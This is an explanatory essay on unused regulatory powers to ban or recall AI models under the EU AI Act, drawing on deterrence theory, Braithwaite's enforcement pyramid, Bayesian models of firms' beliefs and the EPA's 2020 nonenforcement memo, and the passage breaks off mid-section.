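# Unused Regulatory Powers over AI: Deterrence, Tacit Permission and the Review of Nonenforcement

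## What it means for a regulator to hold a power and not use it

On 11 September 2026 a European Commission spokesman told reporters that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The Commission had held that power since 2 August but had not recalled any models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, thought that it was new for the Commission to mention recalls in connection with particular incidents, but that an actual recall was unlikely.

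A standby prohibition power is a regulator's legal authority to ban, suspend, withdraw or recall a product, held in reserve and rarely or never used. Lawyers and regulators have long been familiar with such powers in medicines, banking, aviation and telephones. People disagree about how these powers affect firms while they go unused. Firms may behave well because the regulator could shut them out of the market. They may also conclude from a long run of inaction that nobody objects to what they do.

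### Terms

Two kinds of body hold such powers under the AI Act, the regulation on artificial intelligence that the EU adopted in 2024. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, enforces the Act against providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their own products. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Office also covers AI systems that a company builds on its own model and AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. Market surveillance authorities, which each member state appoints, enforce the Act against most other systems. Under Article 83, such an authority takes steps to restrict, prohibit, recall or withdraw a high-risk system if its provider does not correct certain formal faults, such as a missing registration.

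No regulator pursues every breach. Enforcement discretion is a regulator's freedom to choose which breaches to pursue, when, and with what sanction. In *Managing Discretion* (2001), the legal scholar Julia Black argues that rules cannot abolish this freedom, because somebody has to interpret each rule before applying it.

Nonenforcement means not acting against a known or likely breach, whether by announced policy, by choice in a single case or by neglect. A regulator has a general nonenforcement policy if it announces that it will not enforce a rule against a whole class of firms or conduct. Regulatory forbearance is a narrower term for deliberately holding back a rule or sanction that applies, usually to give firms time. Much nonenforcement is ordinary practice. Black's survey of field studies describes inspectors who accept substandard conditions for a while, overlook an occasional lapse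 by a firm with a good record, or let pass conduct that breaks the letter of a rule but serves its purpose.

Conduct has de facto permission when the law forbids it but firms treat it as allowed because nobody acts against it, whether or not the regulator intends this. A decision not to enforce is reviewable if a court, auditor, ombudsman or legislature can examine it and demand reasons or a new decision. Many decisions not to enforce are not reviewable in court, and American judges have presumed that they are unreviewable since the Supreme Court decided *Heckler v. Chaney* in 1985.

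An enforcement pyramid is a ladder of sanctions that a regulator climbs only when milder steps fail. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's 1992 version, which Black reproduces, starts with persuasion and rises through a warning letter, a civil penalty, a criminal penalty and suspension of the firm's licence to revocation of the licence. A regulator that uses this method successfully will seldom reach the top. Peter Grabosky and Braithwaite called an agency with very great powers that it hardly ever uses a "benign big gun". This was one of seven types in a study of 101 Australian agencies, most of which were instead "token enforcers" that carried out perfunctory inspections and occasionally imposed perfunctory sanctions. A count of revoked licences would not distinguish a strong agency that seldom needs its power from a weak one that makes only a token effort to enforce the rules.

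### Four meanings of silence

When a regulator has not announced any enforcement action, there are four possible explanations. No firm has broken the rule, a firm has broken it without the regulator noticing, the regulator knows of the breach and tolerates it, or the regulator knows and is dealing with the firm through private meetings and letters. Only toleration is plainly nonenforcement. A regulator that presses a firm privately is still acting, and one that has missed a breach has been neglectful only if it had reason to look.

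The absence of announced enforcement is weak evidence of how well a rule is obeyed or what its regulator is doing. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that, a year after the Act's first bans took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement or other regulatory action on them. Everyone may have complied, or the authorities may have missed violations, tolerated them or issued many confidential warnings.

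How much an outsider can work out depends on whether a breach would be visible from outside the company. Providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content they used for training, so anyone can check whether one is missing. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission has sought more transparency from providers that had not published one. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess the risk that people will lose control of those models, but they do this work internally, so an outsider who sees no breach cannot tell whether they have complied.

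An outsider who finds a breach may not know whether the regulator is aware of it, but can make sure by reporting it. In August 2026, the AI Office opened complaint and whistleblower tools and promised to treat what it receives as confidential. A complainant who uses them knows that the Office has the information, but may not learn what it does next.

Toleration and private handling are the hardest pair to tell apart. The Commission's page *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as a first tool of choice, with formal powers available where the dialogues are not sufficient. A provider in such talks and a provider that the Office has decided to leave alone look the same to outsiders. Formal steps can be nearly as opaque. When the Commission first used its new powers, in August 2026, the responsible commissioner,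 Henna Virkkunen, did not name the companies that had received its demands for information, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Outsiders mostly learn the difference when an official tells them or a journalist finds out, as with the investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic that Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October.

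A company usually knows whether it has broken a rule, and it knows whether the regulator has contacted it, but it knows little more than the public does about its competitors. If a rival releases a product that may break the rules and no sanction follows, the company cannot tell whether the regulator approved the product, missed it or challenged it privately. It must still decide whether to release a similar product.

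### A ban and a power to ban

A ban that a legislature writes into law applies without any further decision. Article 5 of the AI Act, for example, lists practices that "shall be prohibited", including building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet, and inferring people's emotions at work or school except for medical or safety reasons. Since 2 February 2025, a company that sells a system for one of these practices has broken the law on the day of the sale, even if no official knows of the sale or objects to it. In July 2026 the EU added two more bans, which apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. The Slovenian regulator AKOS, in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes them as covering systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent and systems that generate child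 sexual abuse material.

For its first six months, the ban in Article 5 of the AI Act had almost no regulator to enforce it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices* note that member states did not have to appoint a market surveillance authority until 2 August 2025. The ban still had legal force. The law firm Paul Weiss, in *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, advised clients that affected people could already ask national courts for an injunction, though the Act gave them no express right to damages. Regulators' silence in those months is not evidence that they tolerated banned practices, because they did not yet have the power to act.

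Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission "may request" that a provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". Until the Commission makes that judgement and sends a request, Article 93 requires nothing of the provider. The AI Office may first open a structured dialogue with the provider. Some models are classed as having systemic risk, the Act's term for the most advanced models, which could do harm on a large scale. If the provider of such a model offers commitments during the dialogue to reduce that risk, the Commission may make them binding and declare the matter closed. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that fails to comply with a request. Cornelißen gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

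Disuse therefore means something different in each case. If nobody enforces Article 5, a forbidden product stays on sale but remains forbidden. Article 93 bans nothing until the Commission uses it, so a model left on sale is not a forbidden product. Its provider may have broken other duties in the Act, on documentation or on risk, and firms could come to treat those breaches as permitted.

Officials also have to exercise judgement over a direct ban, so the contrast is not perfectly sharp. Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) tells companies in *Prohibited practices* that applying Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment. A firm at the edge of the definition may not know that it has broken the ban until an authority or a court says so.

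### Why agencies hold back

A shortage of staff is the first reason given for leaving a power unused. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies ranging from new firms to OpenAI and DeepSeek. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the Office has the legal powers and that the Commission must give it political backing, resources and technical expertise. Black doubts that scarce resources explain much by themselves. She reads the research as showing that agencies spend what they have on whatever they believe will work, so an agency that regards prosecution as a sign of failure will not set money aside for it.

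Gathering evidence is a separate problem when the firm under suspicion holds most of it. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* that an AI Office official said in March 2026 that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, even through the mandatory dataset summary. At the time, the Commission could not compel them to share it. It now can, and it can fine a provider for a misleading answer. But under Article 93 it can ask for measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The text sets no such condition for a recall, but the Commission would probably struggle to defend a recall in court if it acted on weaker grounds.

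Black describes enforcers who worry that a court will read the rule narrowly and so authorise a lower standard than the agency wants, which can happen even when the agency wins on the facts. The AI Act leaves plenty of room for such a ruling. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that experts have not agreed how the Office can use its powers on a model that its developer is still testing. An agency that keeps such a question out of court can go on claiming the wider reading. Large companies are also better able than small ones to contest a sanction, and the best-known companies the AI Office supervises are very large.

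Political pressure can make a regulator more or less likely to use its powers. Dawn's *EU unveils recommendations to rein in powerful AI models* (2025) reported that Brussels was under "fierce pressure" to delay enforcement in July 2025, shortly before the duties for general-purpose models began, with European technology firms and some American ones asking it to slow down. Black finds that agencies under political or media attention are more likely to impose sanctions, though perhaps only while the attention lasts.

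A regulator may also leave a power unused to keep firms cooperative. Persuasion costs less than litigation, and a firm that trusts the inspector is more likely to volunteer what has gone wrong. Grabosky and Braithwaite found that Australian agencies used formal sanctions less when they oversaw few firms, when those firms were similar, and when inspectors often met the same people. The AI Office fits that description fairly well. It sent its first round of information requests to a little over 30 providers, and Cornelißen notes that these were mainly providers not already in informal contact with it.

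Lastly, a product may have too many users for a regulator to remove it without hurting them. Black's example is the telephone company British Telecom. A threat to revoke a consumer credit firm's licence is believable because customers can go to many other firms, but hardly anyone would have believed the same threat against British Telecom. A widely used AI model lies somewhere between the two, depending on how easily its customers can switch. Cornelißen advises businesses that build on such models to plan for losing one in the EU, which is unlikely but would have a high impact on products that rely on AI agents.

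These reasons lead to different kinds of nonenforcement. When regulators have too few staff or poor evidence, breaches go undetected. When they want a company's cooperation, they raise breaches with it in private. They are most likely to knowingly tolerate a breach when they are reluctant to remove a popular product, and that reluctance grows as more people use it.

### Two claims about what firms do

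The EU's official view is that the Act is strong enough because companies must assess and reduce risks under threat of massive fines or even bans, as AFP reported in Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026). On this view, the power to ban can deter firms even if the regulator never uses it, as long as firms believe it would. The opposing view is that disuse becomes de facto permission, because firms learn from what the regulator does and stop taking account of a power that never leads to action.

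Both claims fit a record with no bans in it, so counting bans cannot decide between them. They part over how firms behave.

| Situation | If the unused power deters | If disuse becomes permission |
|---|---|---|
| Years pass without a ban | Compliance holds steady | Compliance slips |
| One firm breaks the rule openly and nothing follows | Its rivals hold back | Its rivals copy it |
| The legislature makes the power heavier | Firms comply more before anyone uses it | Firms change little |
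| The regulator bans a product for the first time | Little changes, since most firms already comply | Firms across the industry hurry to comply |

The last of these tests is the hardest to interpret, because a first ban may also frighten firms that already took the power seriously. Some firms would also behave the same way under either claim. Robert Kagan and John Scholz, whose classification Black uses, distinguish three kinds of firm: those that weigh the consequences of a breach, those that are usually inclined to obey the law, and those too badly organised to manage it. Only the first kind responds mainly to the threat. Good conduct under an unused power is therefore weak evidence of deterrence, unless one can compare it with the conduct of similar firms whose regulator lacks the power, or of the same firms before the regulator acquired it.

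## Theories of why an unused power deters or fails to

### The deterrence condition

A firm that weighs the consequences of a breach will comply when the probability of a sanction, multiplied by the sanction's cost to the firm, exceeds the gain from the breach. For many rules, that gain is the money saved by not complying. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, applies this condition to a firm deciding whether to install pollution-control equipment. If the equipment costs c, an inspector visits with probability a, and a firm caught without it pays a fine D, the firm installs it only if c is no greater than a × D. Economists adapted this condition from Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime, in which a fine is another cost of doing business.

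If the chance of inspection is 10 per cent and the fine is 1 million euros, the expected penalty is 100,000 euros. A firm will comply if doing so costs 80,000 euros but not if it costs 150,000. The compliance rate across an industry is the share of firms whose compliance costs do not exceed the expected penalty, so a regulator can increase it by inspecting more often or raising the fine.

Only the product of a sanction's probability and its size matters here, so a rare sanction can deter if it is heavy enough. FindLaw's reference pages give the example of an act that does 1,000 dollars of harm and has a 25 per cent chance of detection. A fine of 4,000 dollars makes the expected fine equal to the harm. A ban can cost a firm far more than most fines. If losing a market would cost it 500 million euros, a 1 per cent chance of a ban has the same expected cost as a certain fine of 5 million. This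 is the simplest reason to expect an unused power to deter, but it applies only if firms think the probability of a sanction is above zero.

Heyes gives several reasons why a legislature usually cannot secure full compliance just by making penalties enormous, even though this reasoning implies that it could. The law often caps fines, a firm cannot pay more than it owns, and some large companies put their riskiest activities into subsidiaries with few assets. He also points to a political limit, quoting the economist Winston Harrington's remark that "severe but rarely used penalties might seem capricious and unfair".

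A ban also cannot be scaled to the seriousness of a breach. A firm that has decided to break a rule chooses how badly to break it based on how fast the penalty rises with the seriousness of the breach. If the regulator can only ban, slight and grave breaches carry the same penalty, so the firm has no reason to stop at a slight one. If firms expect a ban only for grave breaches, they expect slight ones to go unpunished.

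Firms can respond to a threat without complying. Heyes describes how they might make breaches harder to find, for instance by adding clean dummy sections to a plant or buying the surrounding land to keep inspectors' sensors at a distance. They can also litigate. William Reilly, who ran the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), said companies and others contested four out of five of his decisions in court. When firms can hide breaches or litigate cheaply, a heavier penalty may even reduce compliance. *Certainty of Punishment*, a study of American factories with water pollution permits, found that tougher enforcement could backfire where enforcement was already weak.

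The deterrence condition also treats a firm as a single decision-maker, but its managers make the decisions. *Profitable Misconduct* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) shows that managers' pay contracts often undermine enforcement against both the company and its managers. The paper adds that regulators can make misconduct more profitable by discounting penalties for firms that report their own breaches or set up compliance programmes. A ban that might ruin the company in five years may do little to deter a manager whose bonus depends on this year's sales.

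### Harrington's puzzle

By this reasoning, firms should break environmental rules far more often than they appear to. In 1988 Harrington tried to reconcile three observations, which Heyes and Rickman restate in *Regulatory Dealing* (1999): the EPA rarely pursued the violations it saw, the expected penalty when it did was small compared with the cost of complying, and firms still complied much of the time.

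Harrington answered that a regulator can make small penalties deter more by treating firms according to their records. He imagined two groups of firms, which Gray and Shadbegian (2005) call cooperative and non-cooperative. The regulator watches cooperative firms lightly. If an inspector finds one in breach, the regulator moves that firm to the non-cooperative group, where inspections are more frequent and fines are higher. The firm can return only after inspectors have found it complying.

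In a simple example, complying costs a firm 10 a year. In the lightly watched group, an inspector comes one year in five on average and moves any firm in breach to the heavily watched group without fining it. There, an inspector comes every year and the fine is 8. A fine of 8 alone would not persuade a firm to spend 10. But a firm that keeps breaking the rule in the heavily watched group pays 8 every year, while one that complies for a year returns to the lightly watched group, where it can expect to break the rule for about five years without a fine. Over that cycle, its costs average less than 2 a year.

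This firm complies one year in six. If the regulator demands four years of compliance before it releases a firm, the firm's costs rise to an average of about 4.4 a year, still well below 8, and it complies four years in nine. It never pays a fine in either case, so someone who counted fines could easily conclude that the regulator was doing nothing.

Harrington's model gives less support to a regulator that holds a power to ban and does little else. The firm in the example wants to stay out of the heavily watched group because inspectors visit the firms in that group every year. The regulator can manage without large fines, but it still has to inspect firms and keep track of what it finds.

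Economists have also found the result less robust than it first looked. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, shows that it relies heavily on the assumptions that all firms are identical and that the regulator knows their compliance costs. In Cason and Gangadharan's (2006) laboratory experiment, reported in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, participants' behaviour changed less sharply between the groups than the model predicts. Coria and Zhang, in *The Harrington Paradox Squared*, extend the model by having the regulator sort firms by whether they have adopted cleaner technology as well as by their records, and find that this would strengthen deterrence.

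Heyes and Rickman attribute the same observations to "regulatory dealing", in which the agency tolerates breaches in some contexts to win more compliance in others. If they are right, some de facto permission is deliberate, and an outsider who saw only the tolerated breaches would underestimate how much compliance the agency wins.

There may also be less to explain than Harrington thought. Heyes points out that agencies nearly always count a firm as compliant unless they have shown that it is not. In 1979 the US General Accounting Office estimated that only 3 per cent of the air pollution sources listed as fully compliant really were. Nyborg and Telle's *A dissolving paradox* (2004) looked more closely at Norwegian enforcement data and found no puzzle. Inspectors were lax about minor violations, which were common. Serious violations were rarer, and firms that committed them faced a credible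 threat of harsh punishment. This is roughly what the ordinary deterrence condition predicts, and it suggests that a harsh sanction can be credible without being used often.

### Ninety-six Australian agencies

The idea of the benign big gun came from a survey of regulators. *Of Manners Gentle* (Grabosky and Braithwaite 1986) started from a list of 101 Australian agencies that regulated business, in fields from coal mining to television. Grabosky and Braithwaite interviewed senior officers at 96 of them, mostly in 1984, and coded 127 variables for each agency. These covered its structure, the industry it oversaw, its policies, enforcement behaviour, legal powers and officials' attitudes, plus a few other facts such as its founding date. The study's main measure of enforcement was the number of convictions an agency had obtained in about three years.

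More than three-quarters of the agencies could inspect private premises without a warrant, which the police could not do, and just over half could stop production or close a workplace. They seldom used these powers. A third of the agencies had not launched a prosecution in three years, and 25 of the 75 that could act against licences had never done so. More than half of those that did prosecute obtained average fines of less than 200 dollars.

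Officials still thought the powers mattered. On a questionnaire that 87 agencies completed, 64 per cent agreed at least to some extent that many companies would ignore the rules if the agency could not impose penalties. But few of them thought of this as deterrence. They valued sanctions mainly for the authority these gave the agency, then for bargaining with firms that resisted, and only then as a deterrent.

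Grabosky and Braithwaite's data did not show that agencies with enormous powers enforced more toughly, although they had expected this. Convictions depended much more on how close the regulator was to the firms. None of the nine agencies that oversaw fifty or fewer companies obtained a conviction, while the median for agencies with more than 1,000 companies was 30.5. Company size also mattered. The 16 agencies that mostly regulated large companies had a median of 0.2 convictions per 100 staff, compared with 33 for the others.

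It is hard to say why those agencies were so lenient with big business. Inspectors at all 16 also met the same companies frequently, so the data cannot separate fear of a powerful opponent from the ease of settling matters with people one knows. Large companies may also have complied more. Sixty per cent of officials thought they were more likely to comply than small ones, and only 3 per cent thought the opposite, but the study could not test this. The Trade Practices Commission, the one agency with a clear policy of going after large firms first, had recently lost a case against Australia's biggest transport companies. It faced legal costs larger than its annual budget and decided not to appeal.

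Grabosky and Braithwaite sorted the agencies into types using a statistical method that groups those with similar scores on 39 variables. Seventeen agencies were in the benign big gun cluster. The Reserve Bank could take over a bank or seize its gold, the Australian Broadcasting Tribunal could take away a television licence, and the oil and gas regulators in Victoria and Western Australia could shut down a rig. A lawyer for a consumer group called the Tribunal's approach "regulation by raised eyebrows". The token enforcers formed the largest cluster, with 25 agencies.

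The cluster is a little less surprising because the researchers had already put part of the pattern into the data. One of their 39 variables recorded whether an agency had enormous financial powers over companies that it threatened to use but never did. The researchers also admitted that a few agencies in the cluster, including the patents office, made little theoretical sense there.

A larger problem is that the study's data cannot show how effective any of the 96 agencies were in achieving their goals, as Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) warn in *Responsive Regulation*. Grabosky and Braithwaite ended by asking whether such agencies, with only a sign of disapproval, can really change what companies do, and they left the question open.

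### Tit-for-tat enforcement

Braithwaite later developed a theory of how a regulator might succeed while rarely using its heaviest sanctions. It builds on a strategy called tit-for-tat, which the political scientist John Scholz applied to regulation in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (1984). The regulator begins by cooperating with the firm rather than punishing it. If the firm takes advantage of this to evade the rule, the regulator switches to strict enforcement. If the firm then complies, the regulator forgives it and cooperates again.

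Scholz modelled regulation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected than if both did. The invented figures below show what each outcome might cost a firm in a year.

| | Regulator cooperates | Regulator enforces strictly |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 10 | 25 |
| Firm evades | 0 | 15 |

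If the two sides meet only once, the firm should evade, since that is cheaper in both columns. A regulator that foresees this will enforce strictly from the start, and the firm will pay 15 when it could have paid 10. If they expect to meet year after year and the regulator plays tit-for-tat, steady compliance is cheapest, as long as the firm cares enough about later years. A firm that evades once and then complies pays nothing in the first year and 25 in the second, compared with 20 for two years of steady compliance. A firm that never stops evading pays 15 in every year after the first.

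Ayres and Braithwaite accept that the strategy fails against a calculating offender whom the regulator will meet only once, such as a foreigner who cheats customs. It also fails if the regulator does not retaliate, because responding to evasion with more patience gives the firm the only outcome in the table where its costs are zero.

Braithwaite instead arrived at tit-for-tat through fieldwork in coal mines, pharmaceutical companies and nursing homes. He found that managers sometimes care about profit and sometimes about their responsibilities. When they are thinking about money, they will exploit a regulator that only persuades. But a regulator that opens with threats insults people who meant to comply, and they may resist. A regulator can avoid both mistakes by trying persuasion first and punishing only when it fails.

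Ayres and Braithwaite also cite Chester Bowles, who drew on his experience of American price controls during the Second World War. Bowles thought that 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule unconditionally and 5 per cent would try to evade it. The other 75 per cent would probably comply, but only if the threat against the dishonest 5 per cent was credible. These are one official's impressions, and the proportions surely vary between industries. If they are roughly right, though, most firms watch what happens to a small minority, whose example can do far more harm than its own breaches.

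Apart from timing, the success of tit-for-tat may depend on how well regulators can keep the law in line with what people in the regulated community think is right (Gezelius, 2019, *Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement*). A firm that regards a rule as senseless may see the first punishment as an injustice and not as a reason to comply.

### The enforcement pyramid

Simple tit-for-tat gives the regulator only two options. The enforcement pyramid adds several steps between persuading a firm and revoking its licence, from a warning letter up to a suspension. As in tit-for-tat, the regulator relents when the firm complies. The pyramid is wide at the bottom because most cases should end there.

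Intermediate sanctions discourage firms from delaying compliance. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss research by Langbein and Kerwin, who showed that a firm may do best to hold out even when complying would eventually be worthwhile, because it can put off the expense and perhaps negotiate a cheaper deal. Holding out works only if the penalty stays the same in the meantime. When each refusal brings a heavier sanction and more inspections, the firm loses what it hoped to gain by waiting.

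A regulator with more sanctions to choose from can also fit the sanction to the offence. Ayres and Braithwaite imagine five offences of increasing seriousness and a law with only two sanctions, which suit the third and fourth. The public would think both sanctions too harsh for the two mildest offences, so the regulator cannot punish those. Both are too lenient for the most serious offence, so a bold firm may find it profitable. Three more sanctions would give the regulator a suitable punishment for every offence.

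Braithwaite, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, combined these ideas in a "benign big gun" theory. He predicted that cooperation and compliance would be greatest where the regulator plays tit-for-tat and has a full range of sanctions, with a very severe one at the top. In this theory, firms that know how severely the regulator could punish them will settle early, so the more severe the final sanction is, the less often the regulator should need it. He put the theory forward tentatively and called for fieldwork on how regulators gain a reputation for having such power.

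A second pyramid applies to whole industries. At the bottom, an industry regulates itself. If that works badly, the state can require companies to write their own rules, which it then enforces. Above that, the state can impose detailed commands, at first with discretion over punishment and finally without any. The prospect of stricter regulation for everyone gives a trade association a reason to discipline members that misbehave.

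Revoking a licence can also stop bad operators whom threats do not deter. Some regulators told Braithwaite of nursing home owners who resented government instructions so much that they let officials close their homes rather than comply. Threats would not have changed these owners' behaviour, but closure did stop them from running the homes badly, a benefit that a regulator gets only by using the power.

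### Drastic sanctions that nobody believes in

Braithwaite saw that his theory would not work for an agency whose only effective power is a drastic one. Taking a television station off the air is so severe that politicians and the public would accept it only for the most extraordinary offences. Broadcasters know this, so the threat has little effect in ordinary disputes. Ayres and Braithwaite compare such an agency to a country that has nuclear weapons but no conventional forces. They also mention juries that will not convict rapists when the jurors think a death sentence excessive. A heavier sanction may therefore reduce the expected penalty in the deterrence condition by making the regulator less likely to impose it.

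This is hard to reconcile with the Australian study, in which the Broadcasting Tribunal was a prime example of a benign big gun. If nobody believed the Tribunal would close a station, it is hard to see why anyone would heed its informal disapproval. Perhaps it had enough lesser sanctions to be taken seriously, or perhaps broadcasters overestimated its willingness to close a station. The EU AI Act avoids the worst of this problem on paper, since the Commission can demand information and impose fines without ordering a recall.

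Ayres and Braithwaite think an agency may be able to deter by bluffing. They draw on Keith Hawkins's 1984 study of British water pollution inspectors, who could threaten prosecution but knew the fines would be tiny. The inspectors emphasized the shame of appearing in court and talked as if prosecution were certain unless the firm complied. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that a single famous victory over a powerful company could sustain this impression of certainty for an agency that is usually unwilling to act. They also think an agency with great but unused powers is vulnerable when it first tries to use them, because it may lose in court or have to back down politically.

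Officials can weaken their own position by what they say in public. In 1987 the Tribunal's chairman said that gaps in the law had made the Tribunal "a toothless tiger", and newspapers put the phrase in their headlines. The Tribunal still had very strong powers in other matters. Ayres and Braithwaite wondered whether companies still took those powers seriously, but had no evidence either way.

Braithwaite later narrowed the theory. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* (2014) discusses research by Erica Chenoweth and her colleagues, who found that nonviolent movements resisting governments were twice as likely to succeed as armed ones, and that a violent wing made a nonviolent movement less effective. If a more severe threat always helped, the armed movements should have done better. Braithwaite accepts that this refutes the benign big gun idea as a general theory of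 how people influence one another. But his exception is for violent sanctions, so it does not cover a regulator that takes a product off the market.

In the same article, Braithwaite also regards passive deterrence, in which a penalty waits in the statute book, as rather ineffective, which is more awkward for standby prohibition powers. He puts more faith in deterrence that builds up as the regulator escalates. On this view, a severe final sanction does much less for a regulator that never escalates than for one that has started to and might well continue.

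His more recent work relies even less on one large threat. Braithwaite (2018) sees dangers in both maximal and minimal deterrence, and recommends trying one combination of support and control after another until the offending stops. Braithwaite (2022), in *Maximal Accountability with Minimally Sufficient Punishment*, argues that the law should hold to account everyone responsible for a corporate crime, including executives, subunits and auditors. A regulator would then have more people to act against before it had to consider closing a company. Braithwaite also cites other scholars' point that deterrence is close to zero when detection is rare and the expected punishment is low compared with the benefits.

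On his website, on a page also called *Responsive Regulation*, Braithwaite describes a "pyramid of networked escalation" for poor countries that struggle to escalate against powerful corporations on their own. The regulator recruits other bodies to add pressure at each step.

### What firms learn when nothing happens

All these theories depend on what firms believe the regulator would do, and firms revise that belief as they watch how it acts, so a threat can quickly stop deterring them. Suppose a firm thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its regulator is willing to ban anything. A willing regulator acts on a visible breach 40 per cent of the time, and an unwilling one never does. A ban would cost the firm 100, and the breach would earn it 10. The expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.4 × 100, or 20, which is twice the gain, so the firm complies.

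Then a rival breaks the rule openly, perhaps because it stands to gain more than 20 or because its managers never worked out the expected penalty. The regulator does nothing. A willing regulator would have let the breach pass 60 per cent of the time, and an unwilling one would always have done so. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, the chance that the regulator is willing is now 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.5), or 37.5 per cent. The expected penalty falls to 15, and it falls again with each further unpunished breach.

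| Unpunished breaches so far | Chance that the regulator is willing | Expected penalty | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20 | Complies |
| 1 | 37.5% | 15 | Complies |
| 2 | 26.5% | 10.6 | Complies, just |
| 3 | 17.8% | 7.1 | Breaks the rule |

Deterrence fails after the third unpunished breach, even though the law has not changed. A firm that then breaches may have misjudged the regulator, since a regulator willing to act would still let three breaches in a row pass about 22 per cent of the time. If the regulator does not act on this firm's breach either, other firms will further lower their estimates of its willingness to act.

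If nobody breaks the rule, a willing regulator has nothing to act on and behaves exactly as an unwilling one would. The firm therefore learns nothing from the lack of enforcement, and its expected penalty is still 20 after one year or thirty. Deterrence depends on how many visible breaches have gone unpunished, regardless of how many years have passed without a ban. Both rival claims about unused powers can therefore be true. A power that nobody has tested can deter indefinitely, and the same power can become de facto permission after a handful of open breaches go unpunished.

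The expected penalty declines more slowly when firms doubt that the regulator noticed earlier breaches. Suppose a firm thinks there is only an even chance that the regulator spotted each of its rivals' breaches, but expects the regulator to spot its own. The regulator's silence is then weaker evidence that it is unwilling to punish, and the expected penalty does not drop below 10 until the fifth unpunished breach. A public complaint removes the doubt, so ignoring one damages the regulator's credibility more than missing a breach does.

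Making the ban heavier does little to prolong deterrence. If it cost the firm 200 instead of 100, the expected penalty would start at 40 but still fall to 9.2 after four unpunished breaches, so deterrence would survive only one more breach than before. Even that gain assumes that a willing regulator would be as ready to impose the heavier ban, which Braithwaite's television example gives good reason to doubt.

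A single ban has a much larger effect. Only a willing regulator would impose one, so the firm becomes certain that the regulator is willing, and its expected penalty jumps to 40. In this simple model, the expected penalty stays at 40 however many later breaches go unpunished. Real firms would not stay so certain, because governments change and officials leave.

A regulator may be able to keep the threat of a ban credible without imposing one. If firms believe that a regulator unwilling to impose a ban would not issue a public warning or a small fine either, then either response to an early breach will make them think a ban is more likely. The effect fades if the regulator keeps issuing warnings without acting on them, because firms will realise that an unwilling regulator could do the same.

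## What experiments and surveys show about firms' responses

Firms usually have to guess whether a silent regulator would act against them, but on 26 March 2020 the EPA's enforcement office announced that it would generally not fine firms for failing to meet certain monitoring and reporting duties during the coronavirus pandemic. This general nonenforcement policy gave researchers an unusual chance to study the effects of such a policy, because it lowered the expected penalty without changing firms' legal duties. However, those effects are hard to separate from those of the pandemic, which changed a great deal else in the same weeks.

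### The EPA's memo of March 2020

Susan Bodine, who ran the EPA's enforcement office, wrote in *COVID-19 Implications for EPA's Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Program* (2020) that the agency "does not expect to seek penalties" for breaches of routine duties to monitor, test, sample, train staff and report. The EPA had to agree that COVID-19 had caused the lapse, and the firm had to provide supporting documents on request. But a firm that could not practicably report a lapse could keep the record internally, and firms did not have to catch up on missed monitoring that was due more often than every three months. The policy applied retroactively from 13 March and ended on 31 August.

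Limits on pollution itself stayed in force. If an equipment failure caused a plant to exceed a limit, Bodine wanted the firm to notify the regulator quickly, and the EPA would "consider the circumstances" before deciding how to respond. She excluded crimes and accidental releases from the policy. The Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19* (2020) compares the policy to the discretion that federal agencies exercise after natural disasters.

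Critics accused Bodine of suspending environmental law. "I don't have authority to do that," she replied, according to *EPA's relaxed enforcement of pollution reporting due to COVID-19 ends in August* (2020). She was right about the law. But Joel Mintz, a former EPA enforcement lawyer, told the environmental magazine Grist that companies and states took the memo as a signal that the EPA was "basically suspending enforcement".

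A waiver for paperwork can weaken pollution limits because the EPA learns of many breaches from firms' own reports. A plant that stops measuring its emissions is less likely to be caught exceeding its limit, which lowers the expected penalty for doing so. The economist Claudia Persico made this argument to Kowalski in *Wheeler dismisses study claiming EPA role in elevated air pollution, COVID-19 cases*. She added that a firm that stops monitoring may take longer to notice and fix a fault, so pollution could rise without anyone deciding to break the rules.

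### Pollution in industrial counties

In *The effects of increased pollution on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2021), Persico and her colleague Kathryn Johnson tried to measure whether pollution did rise. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. Researchers use the comparison group to estimate what would have happened without the policy. Comparing the air before and after 26 March would not have isolated the policy's effect, because spring was arriving and people had stopped driving to work.

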